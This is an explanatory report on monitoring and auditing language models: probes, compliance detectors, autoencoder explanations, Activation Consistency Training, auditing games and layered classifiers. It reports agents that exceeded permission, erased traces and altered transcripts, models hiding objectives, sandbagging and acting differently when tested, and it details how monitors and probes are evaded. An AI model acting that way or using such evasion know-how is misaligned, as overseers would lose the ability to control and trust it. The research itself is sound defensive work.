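The Llama probe scored almost perfectly on the broad test, yet it blocked all but one of the legitimate requests. XSTest, the usual check for false alarms, did not reveal this problem. Each probe flagged at most three of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, which are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

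The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But a monitor has to apply the same threshold to every request. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. The probe has ordered both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 3 also blocks the harmless one that scored 4. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the two error rates was between 23% and 33%.

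More elaborate classifiers trained on the same 200 requests instead missed many harmful requests. They caught only 20% to 67% of them, though they blocked at most 21% of the harmless ones.

The training data seem to be a large part of the problem. If a developer contrasts requests for bombs and viruses with requests for recipes and travel tips, a probe can do very well by learning the subject, and so can a classifier that only counts words. Schwarz trained such a classifier on the same data, and its AUROC was 0.976 on the broad test but 0.535 on the pairs.

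When Schwarz trained probes for three of the models on the pairs themselves, their AUROC on unseen pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. On two other collections of pairs, the probes scored between 0.930 and 0.982. The activations therefore contain much of the information needed, and a developer can extract it by including harmless requests on dangerous subjects in the training data.

Kramár and colleagues did include such requests, written or checked by security experts. Their selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security requests that resembled attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Schwarz's because the two studies used different data and probes, but the results support the same conclusion.

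Better training data doesn't entirely remove the problem. Schwarz also trained probes on a larger collection with 43 categories of harmful and harmless requests, and tested them with the thresholds set on that collection. On the main 70 pairs, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other pairs, they blocked 5% to 14% of the harmless requests, but in one case caught 56% of the harmful ones.

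Language models wrote the pairs, which may contain patterns that real requests lack, and Schwarz was the only person who reviewed the labels. A word-counting classifier trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.955, so wording alone largely predicts the label, and adding activations did not measurably improve the classifier on the main test. The study is strong evidence that a high score on a broad test can be misleading, but weaker evidence about how many legitimate users a probe would block in practice.

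A probe cannot detect whether a user has permission, however much data it is trained on, because an analyst and an intruder who type the same words produce the same activations. Like Campbell, Schwarz suggests relying on verified facts about the user's role and authority.

### Probes that don't read the rule

Companies also want monitors that enforce written rules, such as a limit on how long they may keep personal data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits probes and separate guard models meant to do this. Each test case pairs a rule with a description of what a company did, and the detector must judge whether the company broke the rule.

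Their own probe, which uses the difference in means, had an average AUROC of 0.952 across twenty areas of regulation. They then rebuilt and tested it with the rule changed or missing:

| What the probe receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The correct rule and the case | 0.952 |
| No rule, only the case | 0.955 |
| A rule from an unrelated area and the case | 0.955 |
| Only the rule | 0.563 |

The rule made no difference, so the probe was apparently detecting that the case sounded like a violation. Even a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews had an average AUROC of 0.914 on these cases. Sadhu and colleagues had decided in advance that their probe should clearly beat such simple methods in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but it did so in 11.

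To do well on the audit's second test, a detector has to read both parts. Each set of four cases combines two rules with two situations. For example:

| | Data kept for 30 days | Data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 90 days | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | Breaks the rule | Complies |

The answer can't be determined from the rule or the situation alone. On 200 such sets, the existing probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models, close to guessing. The best probe trained specifically on this test scored 0.67. A guard model designed to apply whatever policy its operator supplies scored 0.535. In a separate test, that guard cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, but changed its verdict in only 7% of cases when the researchers replaced a rule with its permissive opposite.

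A language model had an AUROC of 0.849 when it could reason in writing before answering, but only 0.507 when it had to answer immediately with a single token. With written reasoning, it got all four cases right in about 74% of the sets it tried, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. The test with written reasoning used only 40 of the 200 sets and far more computation, so it doesn't prove that such reasoning is necessary. It does show that the task is solvable and that the fast detectors failed to solve it.

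The email assistant's owner should therefore be careful about what to use a probe for. A probe may detect that a message contains a confidential contract. But if the policy allows contracts to go to one supplier and not another, an ordinary check of the recipient's address enforces it much better.

### New domains, untidy text and new models

Sadhu and colleagues also tested probes on material unlike their training data. For each of eleven datasets on regulation and safety, they built a probe from the other ten and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes built from the same kind of data as the test. Random directions chosen with equal care scored 0.557, so the probes had learned something general, but a word-counting classifier also scored 0.728.

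Training on one dataset improved a probe's performance on another much more when the two were related. A probe trained only on safety data did no better than chance on regulation data, and vice versa. These results favor training a probe on the same kind of problem it will monitor.

Thresholds carried over even less well than the probes. A fixed threshold, set on other domains to catch 95% of violations, led to false positive rates between 77% and 94%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* trains its main probe on data from outside the domain it monitors and sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless examples in a validation set trigger it. In a new domain, far more than 5% of harmless examples could trigger it. The remedy is to collect some labelled examples in each new domain and use them to reset the threshold, even if the probe stays the same.

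*Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that ordinary typing errors disrupt probes that read activations at only one token, and cites research reporting that over 40% of real inputs contain such errors or grammatical noise. A typo sharply changes the activations at the affected token, but the effect fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads the affected token can fail even though the model still writes a normal answer. The paper's remedy is to read the activations a few tokens later, once they have settled. Averaging over several tokens, as Anthropic's probe does, should also reduce the influence of a single affected token.

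Updating the model creates a more basic problem, because the weights *w* apply to particular numbers in a particular layer, and further training can change what those numbers represent. In the three-number example, an update that swapped the roles of the first two numbers would change the harmful email's *h* from (1.6, 0.3, 1.1) to (0.3, 1.6, 1.1). The old probe would then compute 0.6 − 1.6 + 1.1 − 2 = −1.9 and give a score of about 0.13, although the email and the model's response might be unchanged.

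The developer can deal with this by rebuilding the probe from the new model's activations. Sadhu and colleagues did so with ten new pairs of examples for each model. Across nine models and several rounds of fine-tuning, the AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. A separate guard model would need far more data to retrain. But choosing the best layer and threshold took further labelled examples, so ten pairs are not quite enough to restore a working alarm. A company that updates its assistant often would need to keep a labelled test set and run it before releasing each new version.

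## What does understanding a model's mechanisms add before release and after an incident?

A probe's score can alert a company to a problem with its email assistant, but it doesn't identify the cause. Researchers have looked for causes in models' internals, both before release and after incidents. They have also used the internals to make models harder to attack, which requires less understanding than finding a cause.

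### Detecting and explaining

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a practical standard, that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if its input were different.

One case concerns a function in some animation code, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. If so, neutral names should prevent it. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts.

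The investigator did this by editing the prompt and rerunning Gemma, without reading its activations. A complete investigation of this kind costs $1 to $2, so reading activations is worth the effort only if it reveals something that the transcript and a few reruns don't.

### Turning activations into words

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, breaks an activation down into a small number of parts. It approximates the list of numbers *h* as

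*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, which the SAE learns from many activations. Each *f* is the strength of that feature in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation but keeps almost all the *f*'s at zero, so a researcher only has to consider a few features. For the email with the hidden instruction, an SAE might give the "contracts" feature a strength of 4.1, "commands" 2.7 and thousands of other features zero.

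A person or a language model labels each SAE feature after reading the passages in which it activates most strongly, and can easily get the label wrong. The SAE may also lack a feature for the concept that matters, especially if that concept was rare in its training data.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two further copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both copies to make the average value of

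‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

as small as possible, where AR(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the NLA accounts for 70% of the variation. The NLAs for Anthropic's Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

This formula doesn't require the description to make sense, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and used a penalty later in training to keep its text readable. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions don't seem to rely on a secret code between the two copies.

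Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had started the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The researchers counted about half of these attempts as successful.

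### How a fluent description can mislead

An NLA's mistakes are easy to believe because they are usually on the right subject. In the couplet example, the NLA quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. A claim that the model was planning to deceive someone is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself.

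Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. A successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one publicly released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The judge ranked the right description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the right description with one claim made false, the judge ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. The standard error is 6.7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The false claims were all about the conversation, which should be easier to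 get right than claims about the model's plans.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the claims more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that long training made the NLA worse at some auditing tasks, possibly because facts that help an auditor don't always help the reconstructor.

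Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a researcher's questions about an activation, which is convenient when the researcher already has a suspicion. But the oracle can use the question to guess the answer, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that even improved versions hallucinate frequently. An SAE's output is harder to read but presumably less likely to be made up.

### Hardening a model from the inside

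Developers can train a model on its activations as well as on its answers. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which train a model so that harmful requests produce activations in a direction unrelated to their usual one. In 2025, Irpan and colleagues introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which instead trains a model to have the same activations for a disguised request as for the plain one. If the model already refuses the plain request, it should then refuse the disguised one.

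Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied ACT to models that reason before they answer. A plain request and its disguised version may have no words in common, but the chat software adds the same few tokens, usually about six, to the end of both. ACT minimises

Σ ‖*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)‖²

where the sum runs over those tokens and all the model's layers. Here *h* comes from the model in training and *h*₀ from a frozen copy of the original. For prompt injection, the plain prompt is the user's task without the injected instruction, so the model learns to continue as if the instruction weren't there. A second term keeps the model's activations on ordinary prompts close to what they were.

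Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each model. They counted a jailbreak as successful if any of 40 attempts at a harmful request worked, and an injection as successful if any of eight attempts worked. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the MMLU scores are for the models trained against jailbreaks.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks, before → after ACT | Successful injections, before → after ACT | MMLU score, before → after ACT |
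|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% → 1% | 100% → 37.0% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% → 0% | 90.9% → 49.5% | 75.9% → 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 0% | 96.3% → 59.3% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% → 14% | 100% → 63.0% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% → 33% | 100% → 96.3% | 69.6% → 66.9% |

The jailbreak results are impressive for a defence facing adaptive attackers. Training the same models on their outputs instead did worse on four of the five models and equally well on GPT-OSS-20B. The injection results are much weaker. On Qwen3-8B, only 0.7% of a fixed set of injections succeeded after ACT, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded in 59.3% of cases in the same benchmark. The defence failed on Gemma, where the paper gives the adaptive attacker's success rate as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another.

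The models also lost between 2.7 and 7.9 points on MMLU, which many developers would consider a large loss. The email assistant would face a harder test than these models did, because the injections were designed only to make a model begin its answer with a fixed word, and none of the models was acting as an agent.

ACT doesn't require anyone to know what the activations mean. Shah and colleagues learned more about how it works afterwards, by replacing defended models' reasoning with reasoning that agreed to the harmful request. The models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models trained on outputs lost their robustness. ACT therefore seems to settle the refusal before the written reasoning begins, so an attack that corrupts the reasoning is less likely to undo it.

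### Knowledge that attackers can use

Someone who has a model's weights and knows how it refuses requests can use this knowledge to weaken its refusals. Monitors are similarly vulnerable. Henry cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's recall to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training.

The danger is greatest for models with public weights, because a customer who can only exchange text with a model cannot edit its activations. A company could reasonably publish its methods while keeping the probes and feature labels for its own commercial model private. Publication also has benefits, because outsiders need the details to test a defence. Shah and colleagues released their attack tools along with ACT, arguing that stronger attacks were already public.

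### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem planted in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues devised a game in which the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

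An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has detected something odd. To win, the auditor must explain the chocolate by discovering that the model knows about these biases and is exploiting them.

In earlier work on this game, SAEs helped only if their own training data included the invented documents, so they may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor an NLA trained only on generic data. Anthropic's summary of this work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

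The NLA helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. Even with the NLA, the auditor failed in at least 85% of attempts. At a 12% success rate, 18 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one correct report if the attempts were independent, but someone would then have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

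The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on and which data the auditor searched. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them. When the auditor could limit the search to the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, an ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had a tool that generated many varied texts for the model to continue. That tool needs no access to the model's activations.

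Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker kind of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and SAEs helped little with any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators can ignore useful evidence from a tool or fail to separate it from noise. The study did not test NLAs.

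Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than problems that arise naturally, because narrow training can leave unusual traces. Hindsight can make a tool look better too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried SAEs and probes only after its game had ended, when the researchers already knew which models were deliberately underperforming. The paper cautions that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the tools would have won the game.

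### What audits of real models have found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The researchers suspected training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and later found such examples in the data. This is a good example of an explanation leading to a repair, because the developer could check the cause in the training data without trusting the NLA.

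NLAs have also helped to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If it does, it may behave better than it would in normal use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and had a language model grade the NLA's description of each. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did.

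By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding. The model never voiced any suspicion on seven of those ten evaluations.

Some of these flags must be mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the chance of at least one false flag among 50 would be

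1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

The researchers estimated the noise from 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding agent. The grader flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 14%, so a result just above 5% isn't convincing on its own. A result of 26% is convincing, particularly because the rate on real conversations with Claude was below 1%.

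The measure also changed as expected when the researchers altered the tests. After they rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them. Pushing the activations towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered the measure accordingly. But 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure, and the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

There is evidence that such awareness can affect test results. Henry recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, and that its responses expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. When Anthropic's researchers steered its activations away from the idea that it was being tested, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 8% or 9% in the worst settings, though it stayed between 0% and 5% in most. Steering in random directions had no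 such effect. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even so, a safety team that saw only the original result would have been too optimistic.

### Why backdoors are harder to find

An NLA could find traces of the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model because the objective affected how the model processed ordinary prompts. A backdoor may not affect how a model processes ordinary prompts, so if the tester's input doesn't contain the trigger, the activations may contain nothing about it.

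Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the further possibility that a model can't put its trigger into words even when mechanistic techniques can detect it. They don't know how often this happens. Innocent descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and an auditor would be wise to use other methods too. Those can also fail, because a backdoor in some simple networks can be undetectable even to someone with all the weights.

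A company that already suspects a particular trigger can compare the model's activations with and without that trigger, then check whether the difference affects what the model does.

### What internal evidence could have added after the Hugging Face attack

As Henry noted, neither METR's report on the attack nor OpenAI's contains evidence from the model's internals. A practical obstacle was that METR could not query the main research model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

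Internal evidence might have helped show what the agents knew. One agent treated another's "GO" message as authorisation, but the transcript alone can't show whether this was an honest misunderstanding or a convenient excuse. Clearer rules might prevent a repeat if the agent misunderstood, but they would probably do little if it had registered that it lacked permission. The same question arises about the agents that altered their transcripts.

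Bazzani and Mossing describe a similar case in which NLAs provided this kind of evidence. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a weakness to gain extra privileges and then removed its traces. The NLA's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. For the reasons above, an investigator should treat such a description as a lead and look for independent confirmation.

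Causal questions, such as whether the agent would have attacked without the "GO" message, are harder to answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

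The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly presented one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The best way to find out whether the "GO" message mattered would be to rerun the agent many times without it, which also requires access to the model.

Reading an NLA's description of every activation would be impractical. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so a million-token transcript would produce 500 million tokens of description. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions by averaging activations over a stretch of text. With 64-token stretches, the same transcript would need about 15,600 descriptions, or 7.8 million tokens. In their tests, averaging helped reveal a fabrication that ran through a whole passage but made it harder to recover a secret word that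 appeared mainly at one point.

A developer that wants this kind of evidence after an incident has to keep the model available and train the NLA in advance. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The developer can recompute activations later by running the model on a saved transcript, but if an agent has altered the transcript, the recomputed activations will reflect the altered text. Since nobody can store every activation, Henry suggests using probes to detect specific concepts while the agent works.

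### The dispute over interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a major effort in interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, so they can't predict or rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception. He feared that AI would become very powerful before anyone could inspect it properly, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The audits of 2026 show that interpretability can find real problems, but a tool that explains a planted objective in at most 15% of attempts is far from reliable.

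Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its individual parts, was misguided. In their view, large models are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could understand, and years of work had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study patterns of activity across a whole model. Their approach still uses the model's internals, as do circuit breakers, which Hendrycks helped develop.

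Several results from 2026 support them. SAEs added little in either auditing study, and ACT works without a detailed account of the model's mechanisms. Even NLAs are not mechanistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

However, analysing mechanisms in detail was a useful check on NLA descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 correctly answered a sum with 491 but didn't mention that a rigged tool had returned 492. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how individual SAE features affect an output, confirmed this. Henry also mentions Goodfire's claim that people can now understand most neurons in some very large models, although Goodfire describes its audits as preliminary.

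In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that, in its own experiments, probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. That December, it proposed a more pragmatic approach, which starts from concrete problems and judges methods by whether they help solve them, and wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The comparison by Karvonen and colleagues is the kind of test this approach requires, and its negative result is a good reason for caution. But it covers only predictions about edited prompts, and a developer can usually check those by running the model.

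Neel Nanda, a member of the same team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but is still worth having as one layer of defence. On this view, a method that misses a lot can still be valuable if it provides some signal and makes different mistakes from the other layers.

The results on test awareness fit this view best. NLAs detected signs of awareness on seven evaluations where the model's text contained none. On an evaluation designed to elicit blackmail, the text revealed more awareness than the NLA did, because the signs appeared in a small part of a long answer and the NLA was applied to 50 random tokens, which mostly missed that part.

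## How much safer is a system when the layers are combined?

A safeguard that misses many attacks can still be worth having if it catches some that the other layers miss. Neel Nanda's case for interpretability as one layer of defence depends on this. The more often an extra layer misses the same attacks as the existing layers, the less it helps.

### Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten

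Suppose the email assistant has a filter on incoming email and a monitor on outgoing messages. Each misses 10% of attacks, and either can stop an attack by itself. If their errors are independent, the monitor misses 10% of the attacks that get past the filter, so 1% of all attacks succeed. In general, the share of attacks that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0. If both safeguards miss exactly the same attacks, it is 1.

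With *ρ* = 0.5, the share of attacks that get past both layers is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The monitor still misses only 10% of all attacks, but it misses 55% of those that get past the filter, which are the ones the company needs it to catch.

Attackers can also try more than once:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both miss | Chance that at least one of 20 attacks succeeds |
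|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 88% |

The last column treats the 20 attempts as independent. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better.

Errors can be correlated even if the safeguards have no connection with each other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks are in a language that is rare in both safeguards' training data. Each safeguard misses a random half of those 200 and catches the other 800, so each misses 10% overall. About 50 attacks, or 5%, get past both, which is five times the 1% expected if the errors were independent. The errors overlap because the same attacks are hard for both safeguards to detect, and safeguards trained on the same examples are especially likely to share such gaps.

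Layers that share inputs or software can also fail together. If an agent has altered its transcript, every monitor that relies on the transcript may fail, while a network log stays accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found while developing Anthropic's classifiers that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as jailbreaks. One such bug could disable several safeguards that share the same software.

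The worst case is an attacker who adapts to both safeguards. A developer measures *ρ* on a collection of past attacks, but an adaptive attacker searches for attacks that both safeguards miss and needs to find only one. The combined miss rate of 1% or 5.5% is at most a rough guide to how long that search will take. The search is harder if the safeguards depend on different things. A rule that blocks messages to unapproved addresses doesn't read the email, so wording that gets past the filter has no effect on it.

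Extra layers also add false alarms. If the filter and the monitor each flag 2% of harmless emails, and either can block an email, the company loses between 2% and 4% of its harmless email.

### Ten bad sessions in a million

Attacks are usually rare, which makes even a very low false positive rate expensive. If a share *π* of sessions is bad, and a monitor has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

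*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose 10 sessions in a million are attacks, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million sessions, it catches 9 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

A cascade is a more realistic way to get there. Suppose a second monitor examines only the flagged sessions, and keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and 1% of the false ones:

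| | Attacks | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Flagged by both monitors | about 8 | about 10 |

A person can review 18 alarms. The second monitor checks only about one in a thousand sessions, so even if it cost a thousand times as much per session as the first, the total cost would only double.

The cascade has lower recall than the first monitor alone, because an attack escapes if either stage clears it. It catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of attacks, compared with 90% for the first monitor. Developers therefore usually set the first stage to flag many more cases than are real attacks.

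Correlation also affects false alarms. If the first monitor mostly flags security analysts who discuss malware, and the second also reacts to that subject, the second might confirm half of the first monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, which would leave 500 for someone to review.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. Its rules include allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain restricted chemicals. Anthropic reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

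Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two large tests with human attackers. In the first, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that extracted answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The eighth answer alone took at least three hours.

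Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers in its products were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to break than these.

The first version also added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 queries in a million. If only 10 queries in a million were attacks, almost all of those refusals would have been mistakes.

### A probe and a classifier in one system

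Reading prompts and answers together made the classifiers harder to break in 2026, but it raised their cost by half. Cunningham and colleagues then tried a cascade of two separate classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, read everything and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Escalating less traffic would therefore save little. The better way to save money was to replace the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The cost of the cascade is then roughly the share of traffic it escalates. At 5.5%, that is 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43.

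The probe also makes somewhat different mistakes from the two classifiers. The researchers compared how all three ranked the red-team exchanges from the probe's earlier test by suspiciousness. The two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the larger classifier's. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the probe takes activations as input and the classifiers take text.

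Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. It also did better than averaging the two classifiers' scores, which takes more compute. The agreement between rankings can't be used to calculate how many attacks both would miss, because it is not the *ρ* in the formula.

The finished system, which Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in three steps:

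1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier derived from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two raw scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the system refuses whenever *z* is above 0. A chemistry teacher's question might get 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the teacher gets an answer. An attack might get 3 and −1, which gives 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. The system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the attack through. In a cascade, an attack escapes if either stage clears it. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision partly solves this problem, but an attack that gets a low score from the probe still escapes because the classifier never checks it.

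Cunningham and colleagues measured the system on real traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. Nobody has published how many of the queries marked for refusal were attacks.

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that worked on more than five of the eight test questions, and it took 30 hours to find. No attack answered all eight. The table compares the four systems in the paper:

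| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

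### How much of the improvement is real?

The cost saving is easy to believe because it follows from the share of traffic that the probe escalates. The gain in robustness is much less certain. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the cascade of two classifiers, there would still be about a 50% chance that red-teamers found no more than one of the six vulnerabilities in it. If it were as easy to break as the 2025 design, the chance would be about 15%. The evidence fits an improvement, but it also fits a system that is no worse than the one before and costs an eighth as much, which would still be a good result.

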